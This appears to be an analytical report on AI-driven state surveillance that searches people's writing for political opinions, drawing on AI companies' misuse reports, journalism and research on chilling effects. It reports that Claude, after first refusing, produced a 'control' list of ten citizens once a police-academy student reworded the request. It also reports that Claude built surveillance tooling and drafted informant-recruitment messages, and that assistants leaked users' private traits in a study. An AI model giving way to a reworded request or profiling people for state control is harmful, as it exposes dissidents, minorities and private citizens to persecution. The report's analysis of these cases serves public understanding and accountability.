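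Predictions of what somebody will do have a different problem, which is that they are hard to check even after the event. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that if a model flags a person as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. If the model fails to flag someone who later attacks, it may have missed the signs, or there may have been none to see. Suppose the governor's office believes Marta will join a blockade of the building site and sends an inspector to speak to her. If she then stays at home, the office can count its prediction as a success, though she may never have meant to go.

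Just Security adds that a model may give materially different answers when asked the same question again. Marta could be on Monday's list but not Tuesday's, even if she wrote nothing in between. An agency could run the search several times and keep only the names that recur, but this would not remove people the model wrongly flags every time.

### Officials who trust the list

Automation bias makes human checking a weaker remedy for such errors. This bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence, or one's own judgement, points the other way. Just Security says that studies of it suggest intelligence analysts may put too much trust in LLMs, which sound confident and reasoned even when the evidence is weak. Specialists can misjudge these systems too. When Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the digital twins would perform, their predictions were generally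 wrong.

Human review can leave most of the false flags on the list. Suppose a reviewer reads the model's explanation for each of the 54,250 flags, accepts all the correct ones and rejects only one in ten of the false ones. Precision rises from 8.3 to 9.1 percent, and every remaining name now has an official's approval. A busy clerk reading Marta's entry would have little reason to ask whether her brother had used the card.

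In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli about AI and government, the public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos says a person should make the decision, using an AI prediction as only one piece of information in the file. But he expects many governments to automate the decision instead, because of pressure to cut costs.

### People who hide their views

People who know they are being watched can change what they write. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that citizens in China have worn masks, used coded language and moved from public posts to private chats. During the November 2022 protests against strict Covid controls, people held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to find. Such evasion lowers recall, probably most of all for committed opponents, who have the strongest reason to be careful. The people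 still identified would then tend to be less committed or less careful.

Coded language is weaker protection against an LLM than against a keyword filter. The results from Reddit also suggest that avoiding politics is not enough to hide a person's views, because comments about cars and pop singers can reveal them too. Some of the evidence is outside the person's control. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model guessed Australians' party from advertisements they had not written.

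AI assistants can create further evidence of what a person believes. For example, an assistant's request to a hotel about food might reveal a user's religion, even if the user never told the hotel about it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants running on five recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the memories of invented users, with signs of a religion, a health condition or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five almost never stated the secret outright. Another model that read only the messages and replies could still guess it within three tries in 16 to 37 percent of cases, after subtracting the guesses it would have made anyway. The researchers sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the secret,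 so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

To hide an opinion successfully, a person has to stop voicing it, so hiding it protects them but does some harm to public debate.

### Does error weaken the searcher?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that error is a lasting weakness for authoritarian rulers who rely on AI. If the ruler sets a low threshold for calling somebody a risk, the system flags many harmless people, who may become angry enough to resist; if the threshold is high, it misses real opponents, who can then organise. The two scholars call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and hold that more data or better engineering will not remove it, because serious threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures used to judge them.

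They expect rulers to alternate between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". In his interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos explains that authoritarian rule depends on people believing the state will leave them alone if they comply. A system that finds 100 real threats but also labels 100,000 harmless people as threats undermines that belief, and some of the people wrongly labelled may become real opponents. Local officials in China also have reason to play down unrest in their reports to Beijing, so the data these systems use gets worse over time.

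The main example is China's "zero Covid" policy. Officials enforced strict controls for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on December 7 the government announced a sweeping relaxation. This shows that broad restrictions can provoke a backlash even under heavy surveillance. But the controls were meant to stop an infection, and they confined vast numbers of people at once, including many whom no system had misclassified. Anastasopoulos's other example is a banking scandal in Henan province, where people who wanted to protest were falsely labelled as Covid-positive. By his own account, the labels were meant to stop the protest, so this was deliberate abuse, not a prediction error. Neither case is much evidence of what happens when a government quietly searches for opinions and gets many of them wrong.

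A regime may still be willing to accept false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly concede this when they write that a regime's only choice is which type of error it would rather tolerate. How much false positives harm a ruler depends on who is mislabelled and whether they find out. A lockdown is visible to everyone it affects, and they can discuss it with one another. If 49,750 people each miss a promotion or wait longer for a permit, most will never learn why, and they have no way of finding one another. A regime may also not mind harming innocent people if they belong to a minority with little power. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk scoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China, among the forms of control that are working as the state intended.

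A system that makes errors may still deter people. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a summary of the article, describes a "panopticon bluff", in which a government benefits because citizens believe its system sees everything, whether or not it does. Anastasopoulos thinks this fear will fade once people understand the system's limits. That seems plausible for someone who wants to evade the system, but less so for someone who has done nothing and learns that it often flags people like them.

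The evidence on whether AI surveillance helps governments control dissent is mixed. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that tracks protests, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital surveillance has increased. They note that surveillance may still be suppressing some dissent, and they think AI helps governments that are becoming authoritarian more than those that already have an elaborate system of control. Anastasopoulos grants that in the short run these tools are "tremendous for monitoring populations".

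People also have to act on a list of names. In a follow-up article of October 2026, summarised on the Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page, Lian argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because rulers still depend on subordinates who can shirk, defect or disobey. This constrains mass arrests more than it constrains milder penalties. The governor's office would need many willing police officers to detain 140 teachers, but one clerk could leave all 140 off a promotion list.

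## Which governments already use AI this way?

Governments seldom announce that they search for people by opinion. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies, which can examine how customers use their models and sometimes discover that a customer works for the police or an intelligence service. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Its chapter on surveillance covers operations that Anthropic found between January and July 2026 and linked to China, Iran, Mali and a commercial vendor. The people behind each operation used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Anthropic then banned their accounts.

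This evidence is unusually direct because Anthropic could see the users' own instructions and files. But it could rarely see what officials did with the results, and outsiders cannot check its findings against the original conversations. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so we cannot use them to estimate how common the practice is. The cases also exclude agencies that run models only on their own machines. Anthropic learned of Mali's system because its builder used Claude to write the software.

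### Mali's mobile networks

In Mali, a system called Lakana 360 monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. An officer can enter any phone number, and an LLM writes an intelligence dossier on whoever uses it. The builder was probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the state intelligence service, the ANSE. Claude did most of the engineering. Other models, not Claude, write the dossiers and analyse the intercepted material on the ANSE's own computers.

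Besides producing dossiers on named people, the software can pick people out by their behaviour. It flags those who use encryption or a VPN, a service that hides what someone does online, and infers when people have met in secret. It can also recognise a voice across different SIM cards and match people against the national biometric register, so buying a new SIM card offers little protection. These features don't detect opinions directly, but opposition organisers and journalists with confidential sources have good reasons to encrypt their messages and meet privately, so a list of people who do both would probably include many of them.

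Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. During development, the operator had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes dossiers. An officer can now order a dossier without showing any legal authority, and the system keeps the data indefinitely.

Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the software but did not affect the finished product. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that the government deployed the software with other models. Anthropic does not say whom the service has investigated. It cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups. Those abuses make political use of Lakana 360 plausible but are not evidence that the system led to any particular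 arrest.

### China's dossiers and "control" lists

According to the introduction to Anthropic's chapter, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. By comparison, the CIA's Operation CHAOS sent the FBI about 3,000 memoranda in six years.

In the detailed case study, one operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude read material in several languages, some of it from Chinese and foreign social media, and used it to fill in templates. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each template covered the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and a *zhuashou* ("grab handle"), something officials could use as leverage. An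 official could have looked up many of these people by name, but the targets also included private citizens, one of whom taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

The figure of thousands of investigations a month is hard to interpret because the case study mentions daily reports but gives no monthly total, and Anthropic does not explain whether an "investigation" meant a full dossier or a brief check. Anthropic believes the users had links to the Chinese government, and one of them disclosed working as an information security officer for the state. It is unknown whether officials ever used the leverage they collected.

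A separate set of accounts belonged to people engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly report. Claude refused at first, but when the student tried a different prompt, it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control" and sorted them by what the police should do. The police were to stop some of them from delivering petitions, while other categories covered coercive interviews and close monitoring of movements and communications. Petitioning higher officials is a legal way to complain in China, so at least some of the ten seem to have been targeted for something lawful. Anthropic does not report what happened to them. The list named real people, but it may have been an exercise, since the user was a student.

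The two other users had clearer links to working agencies. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents for supervisors. A local state security bureau used it for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked it for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a manual that taught staff how to make Claude act as an intelligence analyst, which suggests the work was becoming routine.

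Axios, following the introduction to Anthropic's chapter, says the Chinese government scores posts by political sensitivity and then picks people for "control". In the chapter's case studies, different users did the scoring and the picking. The scoring operation, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a contractor with government clients, rated texts rather than people. It took in about 15 to 30 foreign news articles a day, few enough for one person to read. The resulting briefings listed dissidents, activists and ethnic minorities as threats to stability, and some recommended action that only a state could take. This is serious, but it is much more limited than ranking a whole population by what people have posted.

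An operation against Uyghurs in Syria came closer to a search by trait. The operator used other software to copy messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to turn the messages into profiles and pick out people who seemed short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator then sent people in Syria messages that Claude had drafted in Syrian Arabic, offering to pay for information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army.

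Recruiting informants on armed units is ordinary intelligence work, and China regards these units as terrorists. But the operator also noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, where Chinese officials could pressure them, and planned a campaign to discredit journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### What Chinese users asked of ChatGPT

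OpenAI has found similar interest among ChatGPT users with apparent links to the Chinese state, but less evidence of actual searches. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published in October, describes users interested in mass monitoring who typically wanted designs, proposals or promotional material. They did not use ChatGPT to do the monitoring. One asked for help planning a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when "high-risk" people with a Uyghur connection travelled. The proposal did not define "high-risk".

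OpenAI could not confirm that anybody used either tool. Two other users tried to investigate critics through ChatGPT itself. One wanted to know who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other wanted to know who was behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not answer either question.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province and the systematic use of AI for monitoring and profiling, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. According to the reports, police arrested and interrogated a young woman on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also explained how officers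 might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord.

Officials who report on their own work have a reason to exaggerate it, and OpenAI could not prove or disprove all the claims. But it found online activity that matched several of them, including a rare hashtag and a fake obituary for a living dissident. These matches support the claims about harassment but provide little evidence about whether AI chose the targets. OpenAI also does not explain how the police found the young woman.

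OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their meaning and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT answered with about 500 words of general advice on storing data. Anthropic found the same term in its Chinese cases, where "key persons" were people already on watchlists. If this user meant the same thing, the system would have started with known people and monitored what they said.

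Chinese police also hold merged records that could make such systems more powerful. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, summarises a *New York Times* article about an unsecured police dashboard, apparently built for the city of Zhangjiakou. The dashboard had nearly 12,000 entries, mainly about foreigners and people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and combined passport details, addresses, finances and personal relationships with footage from facial recognition cameras. Some entries were for foreign journalists who had never been to the city. It is unclear how the police used the dashboard, and the summary does not mention an LLM reading the entries.

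### Iran's file on beliefs

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both units entered what they collected into a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file listed their national ID, criminal record, social media accounts and beliefs, and had a tab labelled "action".

One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it selected 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. This was a search by trait, but the analysis focused on who interacted with whom. This method tends to find prominent accounts, some of which the unit may have already known. Anthropic does not say what happened to the people behind the 39 accounts.

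The second unit, in Qom, worked on linking accounts to their owners. With Claude's help, it built a tool for deanonymising users of a messaging app, another for identifying people from their phone numbers, and a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times utility. A member of the unit used the extension to collect the identities of social media users in bulk. Together, the two units could find accounts that posted criticism and work out who owned them, though Anthropic does not describe a case in which they did both to the same person.

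The units took orders from senior officials and vetted candidates for official positions, so a record in Arman of someone's beliefs could affect their career without any arrest. In a different case, an Iran-linked user who developed software for state systems exported the contents of a private Telegram group with 244 members and mapped the connections between them. The user also designed parts of a surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers.

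Opponents of the Iranian government have used similar methods. Anthropic found that a network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled opposition group, had copied material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The network probably did this to tailor its propaganda.

### A product for the Gulf

The clearest example of software that infers people's opinions came from a private company. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for every answer. The platform covered Iran and the Persian Gulf region. It placed people in one of six groups, such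 as "clerical", "military" or "youth", and sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

This is close to the method Lee and colleagues tested on American party supporters, and it has the same weakness when few people hold the view in question. Anthropic gives no measure of the platform's accuracy, and the American results may not carry over to Iran or the Gulf. The platform's briefings were in formal Arabic and looked like government reports, which suggests the intended customers were Gulf governments, but Anthropic names none. The project was at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it. The case has some independent support from the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which in 2023 described a similar S2T product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

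Anthropic attributes another operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user already knew whom to investigate, and Claude helped compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the company's cases fit that description. Chinese agencies were monitoring Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong long before they had language models. But cheaper surveillance can also reach people who were not worth an analyst's time before, such as a college teacher or the members of a small Telegram group.

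### Israel's language model

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that the Israeli army was building its own LLM. Unit 8200, an intelligence unit specialising in cyber warfare, was training the model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The unit wanted these conversations, even a call asking somebody to come outside, because existing models handled spoken dialects badly and there are few transcripts of phone calls on the internet.

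The evidence that the model existed is strong. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it anonymously, and an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already described the project in a public lecture. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said on the record that some of his employees had worked on it during reserve duty. It was less certain how the army would use the model, which was still in training in the second half of 2024. The reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

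The sources expected the model to answer questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. That would be a search by name, but one intelligence source said that with so much data, "you can direct it toward any purpose you choose", including tracking human rights activists and monitoring Palestinian construction.

The investigation also found evidence that the army was already using smaller language models to search by opinion. According to two sources, these models helped it find Palestinians in the West Bank who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another tool looked for words that suggested "troublemaking". A stated desire to attack someone may be a real threat, and preventing attacks is a legitimate purpose. But anger at the occupation is an opinion, and presumably a very common one among people who live under it. A search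 that returns both will produce a long list, mostly of people who have threatened nobody.

The sources said these tools had significantly increased the number of arrests. Commanders who did not know Arabic could read intercepted material in Hebrew and choose suspects from a growing list in each town or village. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one of them said. Several added that a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, in which the army can hold a person for six months at a time without charge or trial. False positives therefore have little consequence for the army. The sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing issue in the West Bank than the models' accuracy.

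These claims about arrests rest on anonymous testimony, and +972 Magazine gives no figures to test them against. The army did not answer detailed questions, but said that professionals use its technological tools in a rigorous process meant to ensure "maximum accuracy".

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its technology, after the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit had stored intercepted calls in Microsoft's cloud. This supports the claim that the unit collected conversations on a huge scale. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), which reproduces part of the *Guardian*'s report, describes a system that collected millions of Palestinian civilians' calls each day. This system was separate from the language model, and losing the cloud service did not necessarily affect the model.

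### The United States

American agencies have announced several of their programmes and given reasons for them, but it is harder to find out how much of the work AI does.

In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the social media accounts of student visa holders, according to *Stop the Chill* (2026), an appeal for new legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The stated purpose of the programme, which became known as "Catch and Revoke", was to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, which the United States classes as a terrorist organisation, and to cancel their visas. Support could mean sending Hamas money, but an official or a model could also classify a slogan at a march as support. This is a search by trait, because it examines the posts of all student visa holders to find the few with a certain attitude.

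The department did revoke visas, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said later that month that the total might be more than 300. But officials may have found many of these people without AI. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, a senior immigration official testified that many of the names in his team's reports on student protesters came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or Jews. One of the best-known targets, Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion article about Israel under her own name in the student newspaper, where any reader could have found her. The government accused her of supporting Hamas and detained her for about six weeks. Her case is good evidence that officials acted against someone who had published an opinion, but not that an AI search led them to her.

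In 2025, the immigration enforcement agency ICE asked companies for tools to monitor social media. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the request, which sought tools to analyze "behavioral and social media sentiment" and classify it as positive, neutral or negative. ICE said it wanted to protect its staff and buildings from a growing number of threats. Sentiment is a poor guide to threats, since many people dislike ICE and very few of them would attack it. The request does not show that ICE obtained such a tool or opened a file on anyone because of it.

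US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for residence and citizenship, has made applicants' opinions an explicit criterion. In August 2025 it told officers to weigh "anti-American" views against applicants when they have discretion over a case, and said it would check more applicants' social media. It justified this by calling immigration benefits a privilege. The policy does not depend on AI, but it gives officials a reason to ask an LLM who holds "unAmerican" views, the question Just Security warned about.

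Such monitoring has also affected the political right. In March 2021 the US Postal Service's Internet Covert Operations Program used AI-enabled tools to follow Parler and Telegram posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G phone networks. Many of the accounts leaned right, and Republicans in Congress demanded an explanation. The service said it was looking for threats to postal workers and facilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites this case and the ICE and State Department plans as proof that AI surveillance of political sentiment is already happening. The postal case shows an agency using such tools, but the other two, as the group describes them, are an announcement and a call for contracts.

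Personal records held by different parts of the government have also become easier to combine. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, and sought access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated purpose was to detect waste, fraud and improper payments, which does require comparing records. For example, an agency needs to see a register of deaths to discover that it is paying benefits to a dead person.

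The merged data soon had other uses. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give ICE the addresses of certain people ICE was investigating for staying in the country after a deportation order. ICE had to name each person, so it could not use the agreement to search for people by their opinions. Critics of merging fear that later searches could go further. Tax records show donations to charities, including religious and political causes, and an official who could search them together with immigration files and social media would have much of what the governor's office needed to find Marta Lind. Neither the order nor the tax agreement provides for that kind of search.

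In NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism signed on September 25, 2025, President Trump instructed federal law enforcement to investigate and disrupt the people and networks behind political violence, including those who fund it. The stated purpose is to prevent attacks such as the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk two weeks earlier. Political violence is a crime, and investigating it is ordinary police work.

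The memorandum also lists what violent people supposedly have in common, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. Millions of Americans who will never hurt anyone hold at least one of these opinions. Critics fear that investigators will use the list to decide whom to look at. An official could paste the passage into an LLM as a search instruction.

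The memorandum links broad political opinions to terrorism, and it was issued while the government's agencies were acquiring the tools and data to search for those opinions. It does not order such a search, and its text cannot show whether investigators have carried one out.

### British intelligence agencies

Less is known about Britain. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, concludes that intelligence agencies "appear" to be using AI to gather and make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. The group thinks the tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify intelligence targets. It relied on leaked documents, procurement requests and official statements, and acknowledges that it also made assumptions based on what other countries do and what the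 available tools can do.

The firmest evidence comes from what the agencies have chosen to disclose. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their agencies were using AI for intelligence work "from summarisation to ideation", and to find important information in a mass of data. An agency needs those abilities to look for a bomb-maker, but could also use them to look for a pacifist. Privacy International also points to funding and computing capacity, though neither shows what questions analysts ask. The UK government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, and it reportedly hired Amazon in 2021 to host intelligence data.

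More is known about the kinds of data the agencies hold. In 2016 Privacy International published documents about "bulk personal datasets", collections of records on large numbers of people. Its legal officer, Millie Graham Wood, said that these could include medical records, letters to a lawyer, financial data and "even what petitions you have signed" (The Intercept, 2016). She added that the agencies admitted that most of the data concerned people who were neither suspected of a crime nor a threat to national security. A signed petition links a real name to an opinion, so an analyst would not need AI to infer what the signatory thinks. But AI could help to group thousands of differently worded petitions by cause and connect the signatures to other records. Privacy International has not shown that a British agency has done this, and the agencies' secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling it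 out.

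## What harm do such searches do, and what is said for them?

A search for disfavoured views can harm two groups of people. Those it flags may lose a visa, a job or their liberty. Many others may become more careful about what they read, write and join, to avoid being flagged. A single case can show the first harm, but the second usually shows up only in statistics.

### What happens to the people on the list

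Rümeysa Öztürk's detention and the Israeli army's detentions without trial in the West Bank show how severe the consequences can be, but not what happens to a typical person on a list.

Harm of this kind is rarely measured, but it has been in Venezuela. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government put the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office into a simple program called Maisanta, which it distributed throughout the bureaucracy. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, cites a study by Hsieh and colleagues, which found that after the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The loss per person was modest, but it affected a very large number of people and required no arrests.

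Police in China use watchlists to monitor people's everyday travel. The Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the government proposed in 1998, links local population records to a list of people marked for "high-priority monitoring and control". Hotels, internet cafés and stations have terminals that scan identity cards. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

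Xu also tested whether more surveillance led to more political detentions. The project's second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and city districts piloted in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared the change in detentions in these places with the change elsewhere over the same years. The pilot areas detained about 0.1 more activists per county a year, an increase of roughly three quarters on the average of 0.13. Detentions had followed almost the same trend in both groups before the last wave of cameras, and the result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

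This is fairly good evidence that the cameras caused more arrests, although the database of prisoners is incomplete. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most dissidents or the dissidents had learned to hide.

The same study suggests that people whom nobody flagged were harmed too. Counties that finished the first phase early later spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than other counties, depending on the statistical method, and their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. Xu's explanation is that a government has to keep everyone reasonably content unless it can identify its most determined opponents, in which case it finds arresting them cheaper. This evidence is weaker because Xu identified the early finishers by an award for excellent work, and police forces that win awards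 may differ from others in ways that also affect spending.

False positives extend these harms to people who do not hold the view. Better accuracy would not solve the problem, because a more accurate search would also find more of the people who do hold it, and they have done nothing wrong either.

### How everyone else changes

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed how widely the agency monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the publicity to test whether people then avoided reading about sensitive subjects.

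The study covered 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received 81 million views over 32 months. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. An estimate that allowed for the existing trend put the sudden drop at more than 30 percent, or at 24 percent without the Hamas article, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza.

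The news could have reached any reader, so Penney had no true control group. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, by about 15 percent. Subtracting that fall leaves a drop of nine or ten percentage points for the terrorism articles. That is still about twice the 5 percent fall that two other researchers, Marthews and Tucker, found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

A lasting effect is less certain. With the Hamas article included, views kept growing after the drop at much the same pace as before, but without it, growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 26,000 a month. The wars explain the article's spikes, which is a good reason to leave it out, but the finding of a lasting effect depends on that choice.

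Other studies that Penney cites found less of a chilling effect. Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, and found that people changed their behaviour at once but soon went back to their old habits. Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign of a chilling effect in an experiment on embarrassing disclosures, though its participants may not have been typical. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

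Publicity about surveillance probably put some people off reading lawful material, at least for a while. But Penney measured a reaction to news of the NSA's monitoring, which had begun earlier. A secret search deters nobody until people hear of it or suspect it, although it can harm the people it flags from the first day.

The evidence of lasting damage is stronger for East Germany, where for decades any colleague might have been an informer. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on either side of the country's old district borders. The Stasi's district offices ran their own surveillance, and some recruited far more informers than others, but nearly all other policy came from East Berlin. The number of informers is therefore a plausible cause of any later differences in trust or income between people on the two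 sides of a border. The researchers also predicted the number of informers in each county from the average for the rest of its district, so that purely local reasons for recruiting would not distort the result.

The researchers estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in the density of informers, a little over a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. It also made people less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. These effects were present after reunification, when the Stasi no longer existed. The researchers interpret them as causal, which assumes that districts with more informers did not differ in other ways that affected these outcomes. In support, they point out that officials drew the district borders hastily and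 that the districts had little identity of their own.

The result may not carry over fully to AI. An informer was often a friend or neighbour, and discovering the betrayal could well make people wary of everyone. A language model reading intercepted messages involves no such betrayal. In a talk on China, Xu (2022) argued that human and digital surveillance both deter political participation, but that digital surveillance is less intrusive and can therefore expand without much resistance. Xu drew on an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. If Xu is right, AI could do less damage to trust between neighbours and still keep people out of politics.

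Recent work suggests that people's reactions to surveillance depend on what they know about it. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. They varied what participants heard about the state's aim of controlling citizens, and asked about four measures, from street cameras to more intrusive ones. They argue that people weigh a measure's benefits against its risks, so a government has a reason to advertise the benefits and keep quiet about the risks. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, they argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect weakens as people get used to being watched. That would fit Preibusch's finding.

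There is much less evidence on the effects of AI that searches people's writing for opinions. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that sentiment scoring will discourage criticism of the government because it scans everyone and flags "viewpoints, not actions". The group notes that Freedom House, which rates countries' freedoms, lowered its internet freedom score for the United States in 2025, partly because of federal plans for AI surveillance of social media. But that score is an expert judgement and does not measure whether people are writing less.

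### Facial recognition and unrest

The two kinds of harm are hard to separate when the evidence is a fall in protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. Police forces there buy more of it after unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead tested whether weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect where the police already had more AI.

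In places with one standard deviation more police AI, the weather's effect on protests was about a quarter smaller. It was about half as large where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests. But only the weather was close to random in this study, so the places with more police AI may have differed in other ways. The main result was also only marginally significant in two of its four versions.

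The study also does not establish how the AI reduced unrest. The police may have detained organisers, or people may have stayed at home for fear of being recognised. The study's measure of unrest combined protests, public demands and threats, so a reduction could reflect prevented threats, which can be a benefit, or people being discouraged from making public demands, which is the harm that critics of surveillance fear. The finding is compatible with the rise in dissent that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded, since dissent might have risen faster without the technology.

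### Attack plots and foreign agents

Supporters of large-scale search argue that it could find dangerous people whom nobody knows to look for. A first-time attacker may have no police file, and a foreign agent tries to look like an ordinary citizen. If the only clues are scattered across thousands of messages, human staff could not put them together in time, but software might. On this view, a government that has the messages and refuses to search them is letting people die to protect privacy.

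US officials base much of their case for such searches on Section 702, the law on collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. It expired in June 2026, and its supporters want to revive it through the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the number of foreign targets at about 350,000 and describes them as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers.

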